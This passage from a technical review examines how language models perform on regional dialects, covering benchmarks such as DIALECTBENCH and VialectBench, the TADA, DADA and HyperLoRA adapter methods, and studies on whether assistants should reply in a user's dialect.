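Varieties with little data mostly had the lowest scores. Even with the best model and training method for each variety, parsing accuracy ranged from 94.4% for Brazilian Portuguese to 9.0% for the Brazilian variety of Mbyá Guaraní, an indigenous language. In topic classification, Northern Kurdish scored 68.2 and Central Kurdish 19.4. Script may partly explain this difference, because the test has Northern Kurdish in Latin letters and Central Kurdish in Arabic ones, and Faisal and colleagues found that varieties in Latin script benefited more from English training. The Kurdish cluster also had the largest zero-shot gap in named-entity recognition, 78.2%.

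The Arabic cluster had the largest gaps from English in parsing (50.8%) and part-of-speech tagging (58.5%). But these are mostly gaps between English and Arabic, not between Arabic dialects. In parsing, mBERT's score on Standard Arabic was 44% below its English score, and its score on South Levantine Arabic was only 1.8% below that. A small gap within a cluster may just mean the model handles the standard variety badly too.

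Fine-tuning widened the average parsing gap from the representative variety, from 15.7% to 26.4%. Faisal and colleagues attribute this to uneven training data. Standard varieties tend to have larger or cleaner collections of parsed sentences than other varieties, so training helps them more. Only 20 of the 37 varieties in the 13 parsing clusters had any training data of their own.

In the detailed scores, the whole increase comes from two of the eight clusters in the average. Fine-tuning raised mBERT's score on Standard Arabic from 50.9 to 88.5 but lowered its score on North African Arabic from 34.3 to 5.5, leaving a gap of 93.8%. Its score on Classical Chinese fell from 46.7 to 19.7, leaving a gap of 77.6%. In the other six clusters, the average gap shrank from about 15% to 7% among varieties with both scores.

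Poor data probably does not fully explain the two collapses. XLM-R scored 54.7 after training on the same North African sentences, and mBERT reached 89.6 in part-of-speech tagging after training on the same Classical Chinese collection. The researchers used the same training settings for every variety in a task, and they acknowledge that some of XLM-R's runs failed as a result. Some of mBERT's runs probably failed for the same reason.

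The 15.7% figure understates the gap because it leaves out clusters where no dialect had training data, including Albanian and High German, whose zero-shot gaps are around 50%. Averaged over all 13 clusters, the zero-shot gap is about 24%.

### Counting speakers or counting varieties

A cluster's average score also depends on how much each variety counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put the choice into a formula for the weight $d_l$ of a language $l$ with $n_l$ speakers:

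$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers, and with $\tau = 0$, all languages count equally. Values in between are a compromise.

Faisal and colleagues report both averages for most clusters. Using the best score for each variety, the English cluster averages 75.5 in parsing if its three varieties count equally and 90.7 if they are weighted by number of speakers. The second figure better describes the typical user, but AAVE's score of 52.5 barely affects it, so they also list each cluster's lowest score and the spread between varieties. Weighting by speakers can also lower the average. In extractive question answering, it lowers the Swahili average from 67.9 to 64.1 because the Tanzanian variety has more weight and the lower score.

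Speaker counts are a poor guide to who uses a standard language at home. Weighting by speaker count raises the Arabic parsing average from 64.4 to 83.3, which is possible only if Standard Arabic, which scores 88.5, has most of the weight. Yet Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023) point out in *CODET*, a translation benchmark, that Standard Arabic is not the native language of Arabic speakers.

### What the scores mix together

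The test items in several of *DIALECTBENCH*'s tasks differ between varieties, so a gap may come from the subject or genre instead of the dialect. In parsing, for example, Faisal and colleagues count Italian tweets and formal Italian essays as separate varieties. After training on English, mBERT scored 61.9 on the tweets and 76.8 on the essays, a 19.5% gap with no change of dialect. The AAVE sentences are also tweets, while the standard English ones come from a general collection of web text, so some of the 44.8% gap for AAVE is probably due to the difference in genre.

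Topic classification and reading comprehension do use the same items in every variety, so their score gaps are easier to interpret. In topic classification, for example, mBERT scored 85.3 zero-shot in Standard Arabic and 73.9 in Moroccan Arabic. The entailment items are also the same across varieties, but NLLB translated them from English, so a low score may reflect a bad translation.

Extractive question answering mostly tests how well models handle transcribed accented speech. Its questions come from a spoken test set that Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) built for *SD-QA*. They asked 255 people from 24 regions to read written questions aloud, then transcribed the recordings with Google's speech recognition. Because the readers kept to the written wording, the transcripts reflect regional accents and recognition errors but contain little dialect grammar or vocabulary. With mBERT, for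 instance, Tanzanian Swahili scored about nine points below Kenyan Swahili, and the recogniser had made far more mistakes with the Tanzanian speakers. The *DIALECTBENCH* researchers warn against reading these scores as a sign of general robustness to dialects.

Many varieties in the translation task had no English reference translation written by a person. For these, Faisal and colleagues used a method from Alam and colleagues: they translated the dialect sentence and its standard equivalent with the same model, then measured how closely the first output matched the second. This measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake in both translations gets a perfect score, while one that translates the dialect correctly but in different words loses points. Other varieties, including those of Bengali, do have human references, so the scores of 43.1 for the Arabic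 of Riyadh and 21.4 for the Bengali of Jessore measure different things. The published Arabic scores for the two sizes of NLLB are also identical to two decimal places in every city, which looks like a copying error.

*DiaLLM* (2026) includes DIALECTBENCH's English dialect-identification task in an evaluation of models adapted to Australian, Indian and British English. The task's only labels are British, American and generic English, so it can measure only general sensitivity to dialect in the Australian and Indian models.

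### Matched items in single languages

When a benchmark covers fewer varieties, it is more practical to have people write the same items in each one, as ReDial's writers did for AAVE. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) does this for exam questions in five Arabic dialects. For VialectBench, Tran, Chau and colleagues (*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, 2026) had native speakers or long-term residents of six dialect regions rewrite each of 400 standard Vietnamese items. The items test emotion recognition, entailment, question answering and multiple-choice reading comprehension. The writers changed only the question or statement and left any accompanying passage in standard Vietnamese.

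Ten models lost an average of 2.82 points on the dialect versions, a gap of about 4.5% by *DIALECTBENCH*'s measure. The losses differed widely between regions. The table also gives the perplexity of each group's text for a small language model, divided by the perplexity of the standard version.

| Dialect group | Perplexity ratio | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| Southern | 1.5 | 1.81 |
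| Thanh Hoa | 1.9 | 2.23 |
| South-Central | 1.9 | 2.44 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.7 | 4.73 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.3 | 6.17 |

The losses rise with perplexity, as expected if unfamiliar wording causes them, but six groups are too few to be sure. The models did no worse on the Northern variety because standard written Vietnamese is close to it. Question answering scores fell most, by 9.76 points for the dialects between Quang Binh and Hue. In that task, a model must match a dialect question to a passage in standard Vietnamese.

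The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the highest standard score (77.8) and the smallest average loss, about one point. But a small loss can also indicate a weak model, as with Gemma 2B on MMLU. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored exactly 33% on entailment in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, probably because it gave the same answer every time.

VialectBench probably overstates the effect on everyday Vietnamese, because Tran and colleagues chose items rich in words that vary by region. Reviewers also judged that 6.5% of the rewrites did not preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly. If those rewrites stayed in the test, they could account for much of a loss as small as 2.82 points.

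Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, compared writing with speech using matched sentences. In their data, speakers of 20 Japanese dialects had each put a set of standard Japanese sentences into their own dialect and read them aloud. Four language models translated the written sentences into English, and versions of the same models with a speech encoder translated the recordings. The researchers divided each dialect's score by the score for standard Japanese, so a ratio of 0.84 is the same as a 16% gap in *DIALECTBENCH*.

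With written text, the ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 on BLEU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on BLEURT, which uses a language model to compare meanings. For the same Llama-3.1-8B translations of one set of sentences, the gap was 16% by BLEU and 5% by BLEURT. Relative gaps from different metrics are therefore not comparable, even when the items match perfectly.

The BLEU gap was larger in speech than in writing in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama, it rose from 16% to 30% on the same sentences. However, the corpus had no recordings of the standard sentences, so Mizumoto and colleagues generated them with a speech synthesiser. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing human dialect speech with synthetic standard speech. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. Dialects and models that did relatively well in writing also tended to do well in speech, with a correlation of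 0.85 on BLEU and 0.91 on BLEURT.

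## Adapters and other attempts to close the gap

Training a model on dialect versions of a task narrows the gap on that task, as the VALUE and Multi-VALUE results showed. But developers have to repeat the training for every combination of task and dialect, so seven tasks in fifty dialects would need 350 training runs. In 2023, Diyi Yang, who had worked on both benchmarks, and several colleagues published three methods that use adapters to avoid some of this work.

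An adapter is a small module added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It usually sits between the model's layers, where it compresses a layer's output into a shorter list of numbers, transforms them, expands them to the original length and adds the result to the original output. The adapters in the first of the three methods have about 895,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in RoBERTa-base. Because the model does not change, developers can swap adapters in and out or stack them.

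### TADA: one adapter for each dialect

Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained an adapter to make a dialect sentence look like its SAE equivalent inside the model. They took 1,000 SAE sentences, converted them with Multi-VALUE's rules, and ran each SAE sentence through the plain model and its dialect twin through the model with the adapter. They then adjusted the adapter to bring the two results together, using two losses. One is the distance between the vectors that summarise each sentence, which RoBERTa stores in a position called CLS:

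$$L_{seq} = \lVert \mathrm{CLS}_{SAE} - \mathrm{CLS}_{dial} \rVert_2$$

The other loss works on the individual words. Multi-VALUE pairs whole sentences, not words, so Held and colleagues trained a second network, a critic called $Adv$, to tell the two kinds of text apart from all the word vectors in a sentence:

$$L_{adv} = Adv(\mathrm{Dial}) - Adv(\mathrm{SAE}), \qquad L_{ms} = -Adv(\mathrm{Dial})$$

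The adapter minimises $L_{seq} + L_{ms}$, which raises the critic's score for dialect text. The critic should lower that score by minimising $L_{adv}$. In the paper the critic maximises $L_{adv}$, but this is presumably a slip, because both networks would then push the score in the same direction. The critic adds little in any case. Removing it lowers the average score in AAVE by only 0.3 points, whereas removing the distance loss lowers it by 44.9.

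At test time, the dialect adapter goes underneath an ordinary task adapter trained only on SAE. If the dialect adapter works, the task adapter receives input similar to its training input, so one dialect adapter can serve any number of tasks.

Held and colleagues tested this on seven GLUE tasks converted into four dialects. The average score in SAE is 83.5.

| Test dialect | Without TADA | With TADA | Gain | Average gain outside CoLA |
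|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 74.7 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Singapore English | 70.9 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 1.17 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The last column matters because most of the gain in AAVE comes from CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize acceptable English sentences. CoLA scores measure correlation with the correct labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. TADA raised the AAVE score from 14.1 to 29.5, which, averaged over seven tasks, contributes 2.2 of the 2.8 points gained overall. CoLA also accounts for most of the original gap, since its score falls from 58.3 in SAE to 14.1 in AAVE, contributing 6.3 of the 8.8 points that the average loses.

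CoLA is a doubtful test of understanding AAVE because the converted sentences keep their SAE labels. If "He doesn't have a camera" is labelled acceptable, so is its converted form, "He don't have no camera". A model that has learned SAE judgements will reject the converted sentence and be marked wrong, even if it understands the sentence perfectly. "She a doctor" is unacceptable in SAE and would keep that label in the AAVE test, although it is good AAVE, so a model that judged it by AAVE grammar would also be marked wrong. A higher CoLA score suggests that the adapter makes the model represent AAVE more like SAE, which is what the adapter was trained to do, but it doesn't show whether the model understands AAVE any better.

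On the six tasks other than CoLA, the average gap between SAE and AAVE is 2.9 points, and TADA closes about a quarter of it. Adapters trained on AAVE versions of each task close nearly all of it, averaging 87.5 compared with 87.7 in SAE. TADA takes much less compute, about half an hour of training on one graphics card for each dialect.

### DADA: one adapter for each feature

TADA needs to know which dialect a user is writing in, and people don't always write in exactly one. Liu, Held and Yang (2023), in *DADA*, therefore built adapters for single dialect features, such as negative concord or a dropped "is". The method has three steps:

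1. For each of Multi-VALUE's rules, they applied that rule alone to the training examples for MNLI, the entailment task, and kept the examples that changed.
2. They trained one adapter on each of these sets, nearly 200 in all, inside a RoBERTa model that had already learned MNLI in SAE.
3. They froze the model and the adapters, applied all the rules together to the training data, and trained a fusion layer to combine the adapters.

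At each layer of the model, the fusion layer compares the layer's output $h$ with the output $a_i$ of every adapter and turns the matches into weights:

$$s_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big((h^{\top}Q)\cdot(a_i^{\top}K)\big), \qquad o = \sum_i s_i\,(a_i^{\top}V)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that the fusion layer learns, the weights $s_i$ add up to 1, and $o$ is the combined output. If a sentence has a double negative, the fusion layer should give more weight to the adapter for negative concord. An extra "null" adapter changes nothing, so the model can leave SAE sentences alone. To add a dialect, developers would train adapters only for its new features and then retrain the fusion layer.

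With DADA, accuracy on MNLI rose by an average of 2.6 points over five dialects and by 0.6 points in SAE. But most of that gain comes from the training data rather than DADA's design. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned all of the same SAE model on the mixed-dialect data, and it averaged 85.30%, compared with 85.62% for DADA. The difference is 0.32 points, and each score has an uncertainty of 0.31. About two thirds of the difference comes from AAVE, and plain fine-tuning did better in Singapore English. Because the two models answered the same questions, a paired test could show whether the difference is real, but the paper reports only the separate uncertainties.

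DADA is also large for an adapter method. Its adapters and fusion layers add 192 million weights to a model that has 125 million. A single ordinary adapter trained on the mixed data scored 85.15% and adds only 1.5 million weights.

The evidence that DADA picks the right adapters is fairly weak. In the lowest layers, the weights correlate with the features present in a sentence, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge the correlations are small, and they found almost none in the middle and upper layers.

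DADA did somewhat better on FLAN-T5, a model that follows written instructions, where it raised the average AAVE score on GLUE from 77.6 to 79.4. CoLA accounted for only 0.7 of those 1.8 points. In the same experiment, the researchers tried a much simpler fix on the May 2023 version of ChatGPT. They began the prompt by telling the model it was a native speaker of the dialect, and its average fell from 68.4 to 59.0. Nearly half of the fall came from STS-B, the task of rating how similar two sentences are, so the prompt may have disrupted how ChatGPT gave ratings as well as its grasp of the dialect.

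### HyperLoRA: adapters for dialects without text

Both methods need text in the target dialect, or at least rules for producing it. Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, tried to do without it. Their method, HyperLoRA, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, produces those matrices from a description of the dialect:

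$$W' = W + UD, \qquad D = g(v, k), \quad U = g'(v, k)$$

Here $v$ is a list of numbers giving how common each eWAVE feature is in the dialect, $k$ identifies the part of the model that the matrices will modify, and $g$ and $g'$ are the hypernetworks. Xiao and colleagues trained the hypernetworks on 1,000 Multi-VALUE sentence pairs from each of four dialects. They used a loss that approximates the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn the set of dialect word vectors into the set of SAE ones. They then gave the hypernetworks the feature list of a fifth dialect and tested the resulting adapter.

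On QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, HyperLoRA did about as well as TADA trained on 250 sentence pairs from the target dialect. In AAVE it only matched TADA trained on about 50 pairs, and in Singapore English, where models most need improvement, TADA trained on about 25. Xiao and colleagues chose QQP for this comparison because its scores vary little between runs.

Results on the other tasks are less encouraging. Of 35 combinations of task and dialect, three showed a significant gain over a model with no dialect adapter, and chance alone would produce one or two at the 5% level. The average score rose by 1.7 points in AAVE, with 1.5 of those points coming from CoLA, and fell slightly in Chicano English.

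CoLA scores were also unstable in these experiments. Xiao and colleagues' SAE-trained model scored −0.02 on CoLA in AAVE, while Held and colleagues' equivalent, also built on RoBERTa-base, scored 14.1. Neither model had any dialect training, yet their scores differ by almost as much as TADA's whole gain on the task. TADA's smaller gain on the other tasks looks more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues trained their own TADA adapter for AAVE, the average gain on the other six tasks was about one point.

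### Training and testing on the same rules

All three methods are trained and tested on different sentences that contain the same dialect features, because Multi-VALUE's rules produce both sets. An adapter could learn to undo those rules and still fail on dialect writing that contains other features, other spellings or slang. Held and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how TADA would handle the changes of topic and style that come with real dialect use.

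*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, the September 2026 study of Korean, shows how badly this kind of overlap can distort a score. The researcher trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 8,600 rule-made examples from five regional dialects, then counted how many known dialect words it used when writing in a dialect. The study expresses each result as a share of the gain from training on real dialect data:

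$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{synthetic} - S_{base}}{S_{real} - S_{base}}$$

When the rules could produce all the words on the scoring list, recovery was 91.8%. The researcher then withheld a fifth of the dialect words from the rules, trained a new model on the same amount of data, and scored both models on only the withheld words. The new model's recovery was 8.1%. But it did no worse at understanding dialect sentences, identifying the region, or matching sentences written by people, none of which were measured with the word list, so recovery had mostly measured which words the rules contained.

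This supports the objection to the English adapters only by analogy. The Korean study scored the dialect a model writes, whereas TADA, DADA and HyperLoRA try to improve a model's answers to dialect input, and those answers don't depend on a list of dialect words. The study does suggest that what a model learns from text generated by rules may not extend to features the rules don't cover.

Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2025) ran a more direct test in English in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*. They used transcripts of real people playing taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without using certain obvious clues and the other guesses it. They hid the word and asked Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B to supply it. Their method, LoRDD, combines a task adapter with a dialect adapter. The dialect adapter learns to give similar representations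 to American and Indian (or Nigerian) conversations about the same word, and different representations to conversations about different words. They also trained the dialect adapter on American conversations paired with their Multi-VALUE versions. The table gives the average accuracy of the two models, in per cent.

| Dialect adapter | Indian English | Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 38.9 |
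| Trained on Multi-VALUE pairs | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained on real pairs | 35.7 | 41.9 |

Models trained and tested on American conversations reached 44.8%. The real pairs raised scores by about three points, while the Multi-VALUE pairs made little difference in Indian English and may have lowered scores in Nigerian English. This would fit the idea that adapters trained on rule-generated text don't carry over to real speech. But there were only 160 Indian and 194 Nigerian test conversations, so a three-point gain is about six more correct guesses for each model, which could easily be chance. Any gain from the real pairs is also surprising, since only 11 of the Indian pairs and 13 of the Nigerian pairs matched on the target word.

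### Does the gain come from the dialect or the task?

Training on real dialect data also gives a model practice at the task, so gains in accuracy may not come entirely from adapting to the dialect. For LoRDD, adding American conversations to the task adapter's training data raised accuracy in Indian English from 27.2% to 32.2%, a larger gain than the dialect adapter produced afterwards.

The same problem is clearer in *Improving Dialect Robustness in Large Language Models via LoRA and Mixture-of-Experts* (Maheshwari, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2026). They trained five open models to detect sentiment and sarcasm in real reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, Britain and India. One method, DialectFusion, trains a LoRA adapter for each dialect and can merge the adapters afterwards. The other, DialectMoE, puts several small "expert" adapters inside the model and trains a router to choose between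 them.

On sarcasm detection, the five models averaged an F1 score of 39.2 without training. F1 combines how many of the sarcastic and sincere comments a model finds with how often its labels are right. A single LoRA adapter trained on all three dialects together, without distinguishing them, raised the average to 71.4. Separate adapters reached 74.1, and DialectMoE reached 72.2. Ordinary training on the task therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the best method's improvement.

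Some of the scores don't reflect sarcasm detection. Six of the Indian English results are exactly 80.27, the score a model would get by always answering "not sarcastic" if 31 of the 230 comments were sarcastic, which is consistent with the published share of 13%. The data also has no SAE comments, so these experiments can show better performance in each dialect but not a smaller dialect gap.

*DiaLLM*, published in July 2026, is a broader attempt to adapt models to real regional English. The researchers further pretrained three open models on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of speech and writing in 18 national varieties, taken from the International Corpus of English. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, using standard English instruction data in one version of the experiment. The table compares the original models with the fine-tuned ones on GLUE and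 on VALUE, its AAVE counterpart.

| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | VALUE before | VALUE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between GLUE and VALUE scores shrank for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAVE. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both dialects.

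It is also unclear whether regional English helped Qwen. Its VALUE score fell to 50.3 after the further pretraining on regional text and rose only after the fine-tuning, which used standard English. Showing that the regional text helped would require comparing this model with a Qwen model that had the same fine-tuning without the extra pretraining.

The final stage was preference training, which rewards a model for some answers over others. It changed most of the VALUE scores in the table by less than two points, but had more effect on how the models wrote when the researchers trained them towards a particular dialect.

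### Should a model answer in dialect?

A model could understand a dialect without being able to write in it, or the reverse. *DiaLLM* argues that speakers should at least have the option of a reply in their own variety. To train models to give such replies, it used Multi-VALUE to convert the fine-tuning answers into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Human judges then compared replies from dialect-trained and ordinary versions of Llama. Excluding ties, they found the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British, but only 48% for Australian.

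The researchers also rewarded models for using more features from eWAVE. GRPO, the preference-training method that raised the feature count most, did not make the writing more convincing. Judges preferred its replies to those of the model that had only been fine-tuned in 55% of comparisons for Indian English, 46% for Australian and 38% for Northern British, again excluding many ties. When asked for the best advice it had ever received, a Qwen model trained with GRPO to write Northern British English replied that the advice had helped it "make decisions that align with me core values", which mixes the casual spoken "me" with management jargon.

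The judges were asked which reply was more dialectal, not which they would want from an assistant. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) had linguists who were native speakers rate whether people use each grammatical feature and whether an AI model should. The linguists rejected up to 90% of a dialect's eWAVE features for use by a model.

Other native speakers of six dialects then compared pairs of replies. Both replies used the dialect's vocabulary and spelling, but one used grammar that users might write and the other used only grammar that the linguists had approved for a model. On average, the speakers preferred the reply with approved grammar in 80.65% of pairs and the reply with users' grammar in 4.23%. They disliked "ye" or "youse", "like" as a filler, and missing articles. The preference for approved grammar was almost unanimous for Irish English (99%) but much weaker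 for Indian English (53%), where most of the remaining pairs were ties.

Neither reply was in standard American English, so this result does not show a preference for it. An Irish speaker may be glad to read "hot press" for a linen cupboard without wanting a chatbot to say "ye". The six dialects did not include AAVE, whose speakers might feel differently about a company's model imitating them.

A model that adapts its replies must also identify the user's dialect. Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on this, and even the strongest were right only about 70% of the time. None reached 40% for Canadian English, which they often mistook for American. Training Qwen3-8B on dialogues the researchers generated raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 58.3% on real text from six countries.
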